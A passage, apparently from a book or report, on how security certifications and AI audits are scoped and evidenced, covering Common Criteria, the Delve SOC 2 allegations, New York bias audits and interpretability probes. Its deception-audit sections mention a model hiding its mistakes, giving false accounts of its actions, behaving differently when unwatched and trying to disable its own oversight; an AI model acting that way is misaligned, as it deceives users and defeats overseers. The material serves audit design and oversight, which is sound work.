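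In 1995, the NSA's evaluators gave Windows NT a C2 rating, the second-lowest of six in the Orange Book, but only for a restricted configuration. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that the evaluators used two Compaq computers with disabled floppy drives. Novell, a competitor of Microsoft, quoted the official list of evaluated products, which described the machines as standalone workstations with no network. Anderson and Fuloria say that the evaluation covered "diskless workstations" of use only as thin clients, which are simple terminals that depend on a server. Thin clients would not work on standalone machines, so "diskless" is probably a loose description of computers without a working floppy drive.

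The floppy drive mattered because anyone who started the computer from their own disk could bypass Windows NT and its access controls. The NSA told GCN that no system could earn a C2 rating unless it and its hardware prevented this. Yet when GCN asked about the weakness, one person answered that the NSA had just certified Windows NT. The certificate did not support that answer for an ordinary office with floppy drives and a network. This gap was avoidable. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) announced that a later version had passed in six different roles, both on a network and standing alone, but this was four years later.

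A vendor can also exclude a threat from the evaluation by assuming it will not occur. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an automated analysis of Common Criteria certificates, describes a certified network camera whose certification report included the assumption that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, an attacker's most likely route to the camera.

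The American standards for high-security locks are an example of choosing threats badly. They required locks to resist picking for a set time, but not to resist bumping, in which an intruder strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump and the lock can turn. Most high-security locks on the market proved easy to open by such methods. Anderson and Fuloria say that the manufacturers had in effect written the standards and had chosen attacks that their locks could handle fairly easily. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes one of the standards, later set up a task force to rewrite its requirements.

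The lock standards rightly aimed to keep intruders out, but their test was incomplete. Iceland's national medical database, set up in the late 1990s, had the wrong security aim. Its security targets, the documents that state what a product protects and how, specified passwords and audit logs. These help keep outsiders away from the data but do not stop an authorised user from working out private facts through permitted queries.

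Such a database can reveal facts about individuals even if it releases only totals. A researcher might ask how many people in a village take antidepressants and get the answer nine, then exclude women born in 1956 and get eight. If the village has only one woman born that year, the researcher now knows that this woman takes antidepressants. Controls against such inference are difficult to build, and the Icelandic security targets did not cover them in detail, so a laboratory could honestly confirm that the passwords worked without making patients any safer from curious researchers.

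### Who writes the protection profiles

Buyers can take some of these choices away from the vendor by agreeing on a protection profile. In the American scheme, which the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs from within the NSA, working groups of government agencies, vendors, laboratories, consultants and academics produce the profiles. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), a brochure meant to attract participants, describes these groups as lively collaborations in which customers specify what they need.

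Vendors know the products best, so a group without them might write requirements that nobody can meet. But vendors also have an interest in the outcome. Anderson and Fuloria describe how vendors lobbied over the European profiles for devices that make legally binding electronic signatures. The resulting profiles were aimed at smartcards, which have no trustworthy screen of their own, so malicious software on the user's computer can get the card to sign something the user never intended to.

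For years, most vendors did not use a profile. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, examined valid certificates in 2014, concentrating on products at or slightly above EAL4. On average, only 14% of products conformed to a profile. Vendors who sold mainly to the general market gained little from meeting requirements written by a particular group of customers. Without profiles, buyers had to compare products by reading long technical documents. Even databases and operating systems that claimed the same profile differed considerably in the security functions they covered, unless they came from the same vendor.

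The United States was stricter. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) reports that from early that year, NIAP would accept only products that claimed to meet an American profile. If none existed, it might consider the product, but only at EAL2. NIAP now requires exact conformance to a profile it has approved. In February 2025, it also ruled that the evaluation must cover a product's core functionality, which it defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by atsec, a company that tests products under the scheme, explains that NIAP may now question a vendor whose product connects wirelessly but whose evaluation leaves out the wireless requirements. Under this rule, a camera maker could hardly leave the network connection out of the evaluation.

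NIAP can insist on this because commercial security products that protect American national security systems have to comply with its programme. But one purchasing control, which The Aerospace Corporation's *SA-4(7)* reproduces, requires evaluation against an approved profile only "if such a profile exists". *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) counted 52 profiles. The scheme carried out 81 evaluations in fiscal 2024, nearly half of them of network devices. Rolf, who directs NIAP, presents this as growth, but it covers a narrow selection of the products that a government buys.

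Common profiles stop vendors from choosing easy targets and let buyers compare results, but they can also fix a narrow minimum for everyone. Under exact conformance, a vendor may not drop a requirement or add one that the profile does not offer, so a vendor that does more cannot have the extra work certified. Rolf notes that the separate programme for protecting classified information may require more secure options that NIAP leaves optional. The government thus gave its most demanding users a stricter list instead of applying a single minimum to every use.

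An omission from a profile also affects every product at once, as it did with locks. If a hospital profile overlooked postcodes, every vendor's assistant could pass and still infer payment from them. Profiles also take time to revise. Rolf's March 2025 timetable for quantum-resistant cryptography ran from updated profiles in fiscal 2025 to products in use late in fiscal 2026. A profile for AI models would need a much faster way to add newly discovered faults. It should also let an auditor report serious problems outside the list, even though these findings would be harder to compare.

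### Products that depend on other certified products

A certified product often contains another certified product. A smartcard maker, for example, usually buys a certified chip and only has to show that it used the chip as the chip's certificate requires. This saves money and spares laboratories from repeating work, but it also makes the card's certificate depend on an earlier evaluation that others scoped and carried out.

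Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, measured how common this is. They searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the identifiers of other certificates and found 2,712 references. Two of the researchers labelled 400 of the references by hand, and the team trained a classifier to sort the rest by whether they pointed to a reused component or an earlier version of the same product. The classifier was wrong about 10% of the time, so the totals for each type are approximate.

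About 62% of smartcards reused another certified product, compared with fewer than 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. In November 2023, 23% of all valid smartcards depended on just ten products, all of them chips. When the group checked clusters of products by hand, 170 of 245 references (69%) were to a component that the later product used as a whole, so a reference does not always mean that a flaw will spread. The group argues that the dense references also improve security, because specialists evaluate each part separately and others can trace which products a flaw might affect.

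This tracing worked poorly in 2017, when researchers found ROCA, a flaw in how an Infineon software library used in many certified chips generated cryptographic keys. In June, European governments received a memo that named two affected products and the company that built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government only learned of the problem at the start of September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Even their software could not connect the memo to the Estonian card without an expert, because the link was the library and not the chip.

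A product can also be insecure when its parts are sound. The maker of the Athena IDProtect smartcard used a certified cryptographic toolbox that offered both secure functions and fast ones. The toolbox's documents made clear that the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power consumption. The researchers who broke the card thought its maker had probably used the fast functions by mistake.

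The vendor of a hospital assistant may build it on a frontier developer's model, retrain the model on medical records and connect it to a search tool. If an auditor finds a fault in the original model, the hospital needs to know whether its assistant was built on that version. The hospital also can't assume that a clean result for the original model still holds after retraining. An AI audit should therefore identify the models that the audited one is built on, and state which earlier findings the auditor relied on without checking them again.

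### Design, installation and recertification

The Ware Report proposed three kinds of certification. Design certification establishes that a product's safeguards work as intended and are acceptable in combination. Installation certification checks that they are present and working where the customer uses the product, and that the organisation's procedures support them. Recertification repeats some of this work periodically, "as indicated by operational circumstances".

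For the hospital assistant, design certification might involve testing the vendor's standard version on sample records. An installer's check would cover the hospital's own settings, the software that fetches its records, and whether nurses treat the ranking as advice or as an order. Recertification would follow a change to the model or the hospital's procedures. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria provide only design certification. Visa and Mastercard do some installation checks for payment systems but do not publish the results.

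Murdoch and colleagues also recommend recertifying a product when criminals become more capable. This is useful because an unchanged product can become less safe. Certificates for payment terminals do expire, but by then the manufacturer has probably stopped making the terminal.

A certificate covers one version of the software, but the vendor may have to patch that version within weeks. As Kaluvuri and colleagues point out, the vendor can repair a flaw and technically lose the certificate, or keep the certificate and continue selling the flawed version. The Common Criteria allow vendors to make small changes without a full re-evaluation, through a process called maintenance. Only 22% of the certified products used it, or about 15% without the smartcards. Among databases, 25% of maintained products had a publicly known vulnerability, compared with 85% of the others. The difference is large,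 but more careful vendors may be more likely to sign up for maintenance, and the vulnerabilities may lie outside the configurations that the laboratories examined.

Some such arrangement is needed because flaws often become public after certification. Janovsky and colleagues found that this was true of 59% of the known vulnerabilities in certified products, excluding smartcards, whose flaws rarely reach the public database. They also read 25 maintenance updates that followed a known vulnerability. In one, the vendor had only changed the instructions, so that a vulnerable feature that was off by default would stay off. In another, issued three years after certification, the vendor fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. According to several of the updates, the flaws lay outside the target of evaluation, but the reasoning was in a report that the public could not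 see.

Such an argument may be correct, since a flaw in an unused feature does no harm. But if the vendor can change what the certificate covers after someone finds a flaw, the certificate protects the vendor more than the buyer. Janovsky and colleagues found cases in which vendors narrowed a certificate's scope after a vulnerability was discovered, instead of repairing the product and reapplying.

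The 2024 study also tested how well schemes follow their own rules on certificate age. Certificates last five years, but the German and Dutch schemes require a fresh evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain of components. Only 1% of Dutch certificates broke this limit, compared with 23% of German ones, although some reassessments may have gone unpublished. The difference suggests that an expiry rule achieves little unless someone enforces it. Under a newer American rule, described in atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, "crucial security-relevant vulnerabilities" have since May 2025 been the main kind of known flaw that keeps a product off the approved list.

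### Scope in a model audit

An AI developer and its auditor face the same four choices, but each is harder to pin down.

An audit may cover the weights alone or the whole deployed system, including its standing instructions, filters and tools. An interpretability team will often prefer the weights, since it can study them undisturbed. But customers never use the weights alone, and a model can behave differently once it can search the web or run programs. The auditor also has to name the checkpoint, which is the copy of the weights saved at a particular point in training. This is easy to do with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one weight changes. The auditor still has to confirm that the live service runs the file with that fingerprint.

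The report should separately state the limits of the internal part of the audit, because "the auditor examined the model's activations" could mean one layer on 200 prompts or every layer on a million. It should list the layers, tokens, features and thresholds the auditor used, with her reasons for choosing them. If she used a sparse autoencoder, she should also report how much of the activations it failed to reconstruct, because she did not examine that part.

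An audit of an AI model tests for behaviours instead of threats, but it raises the same problem as the Icelandic database. A developer might commission an audit of "honesty" that checks whether the model makes false statements, when customers are more worried that it will hide its own mistakes. Both are reasonable meanings of the word, so the report has to specify which one the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues object to any audit that treats a single model as a stand-in for the company. They call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer has many models at once, including research and customer-specific versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The auditor may have seen only the best-behaved one, and a small change, such as a looser filter or a new tool,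 can make her finding outdated. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation can cause harm as part of a system that takes many steps by itself.

This strengthens the case for covering internal deployment, the company's own use of its models. An auditor who examines only the public product would miss a more capable model that writes code inside the company with fewer restrictions. That omission matters much more to a regulator worried about an AI system damaging the company's safety research than to a hospital choosing an assistant.

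The organisation-wide approach also has drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a time-limited audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer one covering company practices might cost $1 million or more. If the budget is fixed, auditing the whole company also means examining each model less closely. And a well-run company can still sell a faulty product, so the hospital can't infer from a good finding about the organisation that its ranking is fair. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may concentrate on particular parts, as long as they relate their conclusions to the whole. For most relying parties, the sensible solution is probably a detailed audit of the system they use, with a list of the company's other systems that the auditor did not examine.

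Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certification would specify the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the model, along with the changes that require a new evaluation. Any of these changes would automatically flag or downgrade the certification until a review. Auditors would check slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release when they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

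Nobody has agreed yet on which changes to a model should void an audit's findings. If every edit to the standing instructions voids a finding, the finding may not last a week. But if only a new model name voids it, a company can retrain the model repeatedly and keep the old certificate. The company will usually want the looser rule.

Auditors could sort the likely changes to a model in advance by the checks each would require. Further training alters the weights, so it should suspend findings about internal features until the auditor has checked that her probes still work. A change to the standing instructions affects the model's activations and answers but not its weights, so repeating a fixed set of tests might be enough. A new tool would require new tests of what it lets the model do. A newly published method for bringing out hidden behaviour should also trigger a review, even if the company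 has changed nothing.

### Two scope statements for a deception audit

Suppose the hospital vendor builds its assistant on a developer's model, and the developer commissions an audit of whether the model deceives its users. A narrow scope statement might read:

The auditor examined the March checkpoint without standing instructions or tools. She asked 500 factual questions in English and applied a probe for false statements at layer 30. The probe flagged no answers.

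Every word of this could be true, and the developer could announce that an independent audit had found no deception. An adequate statement would be longer:

> The auditor examined the weights with the attached fingerprint and the service through which business customers use them, including its default instructions, filters and search tool. She confirmed that the service runs these weights. She also examined the less restricted version that the developer's own engineers use. The audit defines deception as leading a user to a false belief when there is evidence that the model represents the truth. This includes false statements, misleading omissions and false accounts of what the model has done, but not honest mistakes. The auditor ran 3,000 conversations in each of four situations: ordinary questions, tasks that the model had failed, instructions that rewarded a sale, and settings in which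 nobody appeared to be watching. She chose the layers, features and thresholds beforehand and reports the results for all of them. The audit does not cover customers' own instructions or retraining, languages other than English, or the developer's other models, which an appendix lists. The finding holds for six months but lapses at once if the weights change or the model gains a new tool. The auditor will review it if anyone publishes a better test for deception. A public page shows whether the finding is still valid.

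The number of conversations tested limits what the auditor can conclude. If the model deceives users in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no deception in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. After 500 clean conversations, the auditor can rule out rates above roughly 0.6% with 95% confidence, and after 3,000, rates above 0.1%. Even 0.1% would mean 1,000 deceptive conversations a day in a service that handles a million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the auditor recognises deception whenever it occurs.

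| Question from a relying party | Narrow statement | Adequate statement |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: did the auditor examine the version we use? | Unanswered | Answered for the developer's service, but not for the vendor's retrained copy |
| Hospital: will the assistant mislead nurses about why it ranked a patient highly? | Unanswered | Partly answered, since the tests cover false accounts of the model's actions but not the vendor's instructions or the hospital's records |
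| Insurer: how often will the model deceive users? | Unanswered outside simple factual questions | Answered with an upper limit for four situations, but not for the actual mix of customers |
| Regulator: do models inside the company deceive its staff? | Unanswered | Answered for one internal version, but not for the models in the appendix |
| Anyone: does the finding still hold today? | Unanswered | Answered on the public page, if the developer reports its changes |
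| Member of the public: can the model manipulate people with true statements? | Unanswered | Unanswered |

Even with the adequate statement, the hospital's vendor would need a separate audit of the finished assistant, and somebody would have to check the installation at the hospital. But the hospital can see from the statement that these steps are missing, whereas the narrow one might lead it to think the matter was settled.

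The auditor should also write the scope statement before testing begins, and publish any later change with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. Otherwise a developer that sees troubling early results could ask her to drop the tests in which nobody appears to be watching, and the final report would accurately describe the remaining three situations without disclosing the omission.

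## Checking documents instead of testing the product

An auditor who accepts the longer scope statement still has to decide how to gather the evidence. She could run all 12,000 conversations herself, or she could only read the developer's account of conversations its own staff ran and check that a manager signed it. Her conclusion might be worded the same either way.

Evidence in an audit can establish three different things. Suppose the hospital vendor promises that payment does not affect its ranking:

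- A procedure exists. The vendor's manual requires a payment test before every release.
- Staff followed the procedure. A dated record shows that an engineer ran the test in March and a manager approved the release.
- The product resists the failure. The auditor varies insurers and postcodes in 10,000 records, and the ranks stay the same.

Paperwork compliance means presenting a written procedure, or a record that staff followed it, as if it showed that the product resists the failure. This can happen without anyone lying. The manual and the record may both be genuine, even though the test in the manual varies only the insurer's name.

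The formula for the worth of a pass applies to documents too. Suppose 90% of vendors with sound assistants can produce a manual and signed records, and 80% of vendors with faulty ones can too. Of the 1,000 assistants in the earlier example, 810 sound ones and 80 faulty ones would pass a document check. About 9% of those that passed would be faulty, compared with 10% before the check. Documents are easy to produce, so sound and faulty assistants will often pass at similar rates. The check would be worth more if preparing the documents led vendors to find and repair faults, as defenders of such audits say it does.

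### What Common Criteria laboratories read and tested

Most certified products were at a middle assurance level, from EAL2 to EAL4. These levels accounted for 176 of the 186 products in a list that Route Fifty printed in 2007. For EAL4, the highest level that all member countries recognised, the vendor gave the laboratory a specification, general and detailed designs, user manuals, records of its own tests, and an account of how it controlled changes to the product. The evaluators checked that these documents were complete and agreed with one another. They also read a sample of the source code, repeated some of the vendor's tests, added some of their own, and looked for weaknesses that a fairly unskilled attacker could exploit. At EAL2 and EAL3, they saw less of the design and did not have to read any code.

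Critics often described these evaluations without mentioning the testing involved. "You are not testing the product at all," Paller told Route Fifty. "You are testing the paperwork." Shapiro wrote in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that evaluators at this level did not have to examine the software at all. He compared the process to an accounting audit in which the auditor confirms that the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers.

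Both exaggerated, but they were partly right about the tests' purpose. Evaluators mostly tested whether security functions matched their specification, for example whether the system refused a wrong password. Attackers usually look for behaviour that nobody specified, such as how the system handles a message that is too long. Shapiro told Route Fifty that even the highest levels, which required a close match between code and specification, did not require a search of the code for bugs. A buyer could therefore trust the specification without having much reason to trust the program.

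Shapiro's example was Windows 2000, which received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Its protection profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It also described the risk to the protected assets as moderate. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called such wording a form of "grade inflation", which he attributed to a fear that people would think assurance impossibly difficult. Less than a year after the certificate was issued, the Blaster worm took over large numbers of Windows computers, including many running Windows 2000, by sending a malformed request to a network service. The certificate did not cover protection against worms, so the laboratory could have done everything the standard required.

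Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people misunderstand, and often overstate, what an assurance level implies about a product's security. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not help a buyer who has already made that mistake.

Some vendors had little faith in the process either. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, told Route Fifty that the company was "just going through the motions". He said that any software could contain vulnerabilities, and that nothing in a protection profile assured customers that the vendor had handled them well.

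NIAP's later profiles address part of this criticism by prescribing specific tests for each requirement, which gives evaluators less freedom to accept a well-written document in place of a test result.

### Whether evaluation improved the products

The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. NIAP officials said evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. Laboratory staff agreed, and said vendors often adopted the test methods and documentation they had needed for the evaluation. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported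 some benefit, most often help in choosing what to buy.

These findings suggest that paperwork can improve a product indirectly. An engineer who has to write down how a firewall handles each kind of message may notice one it handles badly. A better development process could also benefit products that a laboratory never examines.

But almost all of this evidence is testimony from people inside the scheme. One laboratory reported flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated, which shows that the evaluators read carefully but is little evidence about the software. The average of two or three fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remained. A vendor could also avoid fixing a flaw by removing the faulty feature from the evaluation, and still get a certificate for the rest.

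GAO's main criticism was that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. The laboratories had records of flaws and fixes, but NIAP had not collected them because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, which would not have had to reveal any vendor's secrets.

Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company, studied 860 security evaluations from 1984 to 2005. Jackson reports in *The Common Criteria* that Smith believed evaluation does produce more secure products, though at a high price. A typical evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000, and aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could double the development time. Smith judged the system poor but "better than nothing". Jackson's figures cover cost and participation, so they do not show whether evaluation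 makes products more secure.

Smith also found that 49% of participating vendors appeared to have left evaluation programmes since 2002, even after he allowed for mergers and business failures. This weakens the testimony GAO collected, because the vendors still taking part may have been the ones that found evaluation useful.

AI developers could easily repeat the mistake with the nondisclosure agreements. Their auditors will sign them too, and a company will not want to publish every fault an auditor finds. But the contracts could let auditors report anonymous fault counts to a common body, including how serious the faults were and whether the company fixed them. Without these counts, supporters of AI audits may still have to rely on the same sort of testimony in twenty years.

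### The allegations against Delve

Even an honest SOC 2 report is about procedures. An accountancy firm examines a service company's controls over its customers' data, such as removing access when an employee leaves. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated during a set period. Customers often treat the report as proof that the company is secure, but the auditor does not promise that the company's systems would withstand an attack.

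Dozens of companies sell software that helps businesses prepare for SOC 2 reports. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* warned that some promised "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although SOC 2 examinations never use that term. A month later, an anonymous writer accused one such company, Delve, of fraud.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working for a customer of the company Delve and investigating it with users from other customers. According to the post, Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, along with ready-made risk assessments and security incidents, which customers could accept with a click. DeepDelver also alleges that a public page listed a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work, that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that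 audit firms signed the reports without checking them independently.

Part of the case against Delve rests on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of client reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the alleged findings. Nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors, appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had identical conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence. Some conclusions were allegedly written before the observation period had ended.

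Identical wording by itself proves little, because accountants use standard forms for their opinions and copying a template also copies its mistakes. Conclusions written before the end of the audit period would be much more serious, because nobody could yet know whether the controls had worked throughout it. Identical tests would also be hard to justify for companies with different systems.

DeepDelver has direct experience but also a stake in the matter. DeepDelver admits in the post that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. If that is true, at least one customer knowingly took part in the inaccurate paperwork.

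The American Bazaar reports that Delve called the post misleading and inaccurate. Delve says that independent auditors issue the reports, that customers can choose their auditor, and that the allegedly fabricated evidence was standard templates. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes its later statement, "We have never signed an audit report." This does not settle the main question, because DeepDelver accuses Delve of writing conclusions that others signed. The point about templates could be a good answer. A template for board minutes is harmless if the board then meets and somebody records what it decided, but it becomes false evidence if the customer submits it without a meeting. To find out which happened, investigators would have to compare the reports with customers' records.

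The AICPA, the accountants' institute, has started to look into the matter. Its notice refers to anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor but does not name Delve. The institute says it will act against members who did not follow professional standards and will help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

The AICPA has also changed its instructions for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer may now compare about five engagements run by different partners if the risk seems high. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. This article does not mention Delve either. The comparison should expose careless copying, but a firm could get around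 it by having a language model reword each report, and it would be harder to fool a reviewer who repeated some of the tests.

ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reports that Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI. The plaintiff named Delve because it had reportedly certified the compliance of another defendant, Berrie AI. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator and Delve "have parted ways". Neither the lawsuit nor the split establishes that Delve or its auditors broke any rules.

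Whatever investigators conclude, customers had little chance of spotting a problem. Each customer normally saw only its own report and perhaps those of a few suppliers, so nobody would notice that hundreds of reports matched. A public register of AI audits would let people compare reports from the start.

### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a number where SOC 2 asks about procedures. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of these:

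impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

This is evidence about the product, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The auditor also does not have to examine age or disability.

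For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

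Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because most tools are fair by this measure. But employers with bad results had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits may over-represent good results. This is the hidden-failure problem from the best-of-three calculation, except that here the company can withhold a bad result by changing its view of whether the law applies.

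The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

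The potential violations are unproven, but the gap is too large to ignore. It also concerns the easy part of enforcement, since officials can check whether a company published a document much faster than they can check the ratios in it. A law on model audits would need to define its scope in a way that companies cannot apply in their own favour, and it would need a regulator able to recalculate some of the results.

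### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can already pay a recognised body to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to manage its AI. The company must assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certifier interviews staff and samples records to check whether these processes exist and are in use. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained this certification.

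If the hospital's vendor has a certificate, the hospital can infer that the vendor has an AI policy, has assigned responsibility for risks and has some process for testing its systems, but not that the ranking is fair. The standard requires the vendor to define and document how it verifies a system, but it sets no pass mark for bias, deception or any other property of a model. A vendor could choose a weak test, run it as documented and keep its certificate. The certificate also covers an organisation or part of one, so the hospital would have to ask whether it includes the team that built the assistant.

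ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must use audit teams that understand both AI and management systems, and must allow enough time for the audit given the organisation's size and its use of AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars them from certifying a management system on which they advised the client. These rules should exclude some unqualified or conflicted certifiers. But even an excellent certifier still assesses a management system and has no duty to test the model.

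Vendors can easily shorten "an accredited body found that our management system met ISO/IEC 42001" to "our AI is ISO certified", which sounds like a statement about the product rather than the management system.

### When the question is about process

Some important questions are about process and can't be answered by studying the weights. To find out who can halt a release if a safety test goes badly, an auditor has to read the company's rules, check whether the person named in them could be overruled, and look at what happened the last time somebody wanted to delay. The same applies to who can copy the weights, whether staff can report a concern without losing their jobs, and whether failed tests are reported to the board.

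A process audit can also give a relying party evidence about models that do not exist yet. The hospital's test results apply only to the March version of the assistant. If the vendor routinely tests properly and fixes the problems it finds, the April version will probably be sound too. One vendor similarly told GAO that improvements to its development process would probably carry over to its other products.

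Gaps in the documents can also be informative, as in the FedRAMP review of Microsoft's GCC High cloud service (described in a later section).

An auditor can often test a process instead of reading about it. Suppose a developer says that an engineer responds within fifteen minutes whenever a monitor detects a model trying to disable its own oversight. The auditor can read the written rule to confirm that the procedure exists, and last month's log to confirm that somebody followed it then. With a senior manager's consent, the auditor could also trigger a realistic false alarm at three in the morning and time the response. This would test the control directly, but it wouldn't measure how often the model tries to disable its oversight.

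Under the September wording of the White House accord, auditors assess whether controls work, which calls for this kind of audit. A company could meet that requirement with good process evidence. This would become paperwork compliance only if the company then told the public that an auditor had found its model safe.

### An interpretability report that could not have failed

Interpretability may seem immune to this problem, because the auditor has actually looked inside the product. But she can follow an elaborate procedure without testing anything. The hospital vendor might receive this report:

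> The auditor applied sparse autoencoders at twelve layers of the March checkpoint, trained forty linear probes and copied activations between 500 pairs of records. She labelled 14,200 features, of which 37 relate to deception and 12 to payment. Two analysts reviewed these 49 features and raised no concerns.

The auditor never stated a hypothesis, such as that the assistant lowers a patient's rank because of their insurer. The 12 payment features are not evidence for or against such a hypothesis, since almost any model that reads hospital records will represent insurers somewhere. Similarly, a model that can follow a detective story will have features related to deception, whether or not it deceives anyone. The auditor's account describes a lot of work, though, and a hospital manager might find it more convincing than a table of changed ranks.

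The report also lacks error rates, so the manager cannot tell how many of the 14,200 labels are wrong, or how often the same procedure would raise no concerns about an assistant known to be biased. The auditor did not say what would have counted as a concern. If no result would have led her to fail the assistant, then faulty assistants pass as often as sound ones, and a pass is no evidence that an assistant is sound.

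She could have used the same tools for a real test. Before examining the model, she would have written down that the assistant fails if removing the payment direction changes the rank of more than one patient in 1,000, subject to the controls described in the next section. She would then have reported how often this test had caught assistants deliberately trained to have a payment bias. Her report might have covered only one direction and contained no labelled features, but a biased assistant could have failed the test.

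## When evidence from inside a model supports a finding

An auditor who writes down in advance what would fail the assistant has a real test, but all she measures is numbers. To get from a direction at layer 30 to the conclusion that payment does not affect the ranking, she has to rely on five premises:

- She measured a real signal, which would appear again if someone repeated the measurement on the same weights.
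- The signal represents payment, and not something that often goes with it, such as living in a poor neighbourhood.
- The signal affects the ranking.
- The signal would have appeared if the assistant had the fault.
- What she observed in the audit also holds in the hospital.

An auditor who reports a fault needs to show that the signal is real, that it represents payment and that it changes the ranks. Any one of these can be false when the others are true. If she reports that there is no fault, she mainly needs to show that her search would have found one, which is usually much harder.

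### What a probe's accuracy means

To train the earlier probe, which predicts a patient's insurance from the activations, the auditor could divide the 5,000 records into three sets. She uses 3,000 to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the layer and the threshold, and leaves the last 1,000 alone until the end. To fit the probe, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to reduce the average of

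−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for private insurance and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probe's output. This quantity is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct answer.

If an activation has 4,096 entries, a linear probe trained on the first 3,000 records can usually fit their labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on the last 1,000 records, which are held out of training, shows whether it found a pattern. The auditor should also shuffle the labels, train a second probe on them and confirm that it does no better than chance on the last 1,000. If it does better, information has leaked between the two sets, perhaps because the same patient appears in both.

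High accuracy on the held-back records is evidence that the signal is real, but it does not show what the signal represents. If most privately insured patients in the sample live in wealthy districts, a probe that detects only the district will score well. The auditor needs records that break this pattern, such as those of privately insured patients from poor districts.

Accuracy also does not show that the assistant uses the signal, since activations contain a lot of information that does not affect a particular answer. To test whether the assistant uses it, the auditor removes the direction and counts how many ranks change. She then needs controls for two opposite errors.

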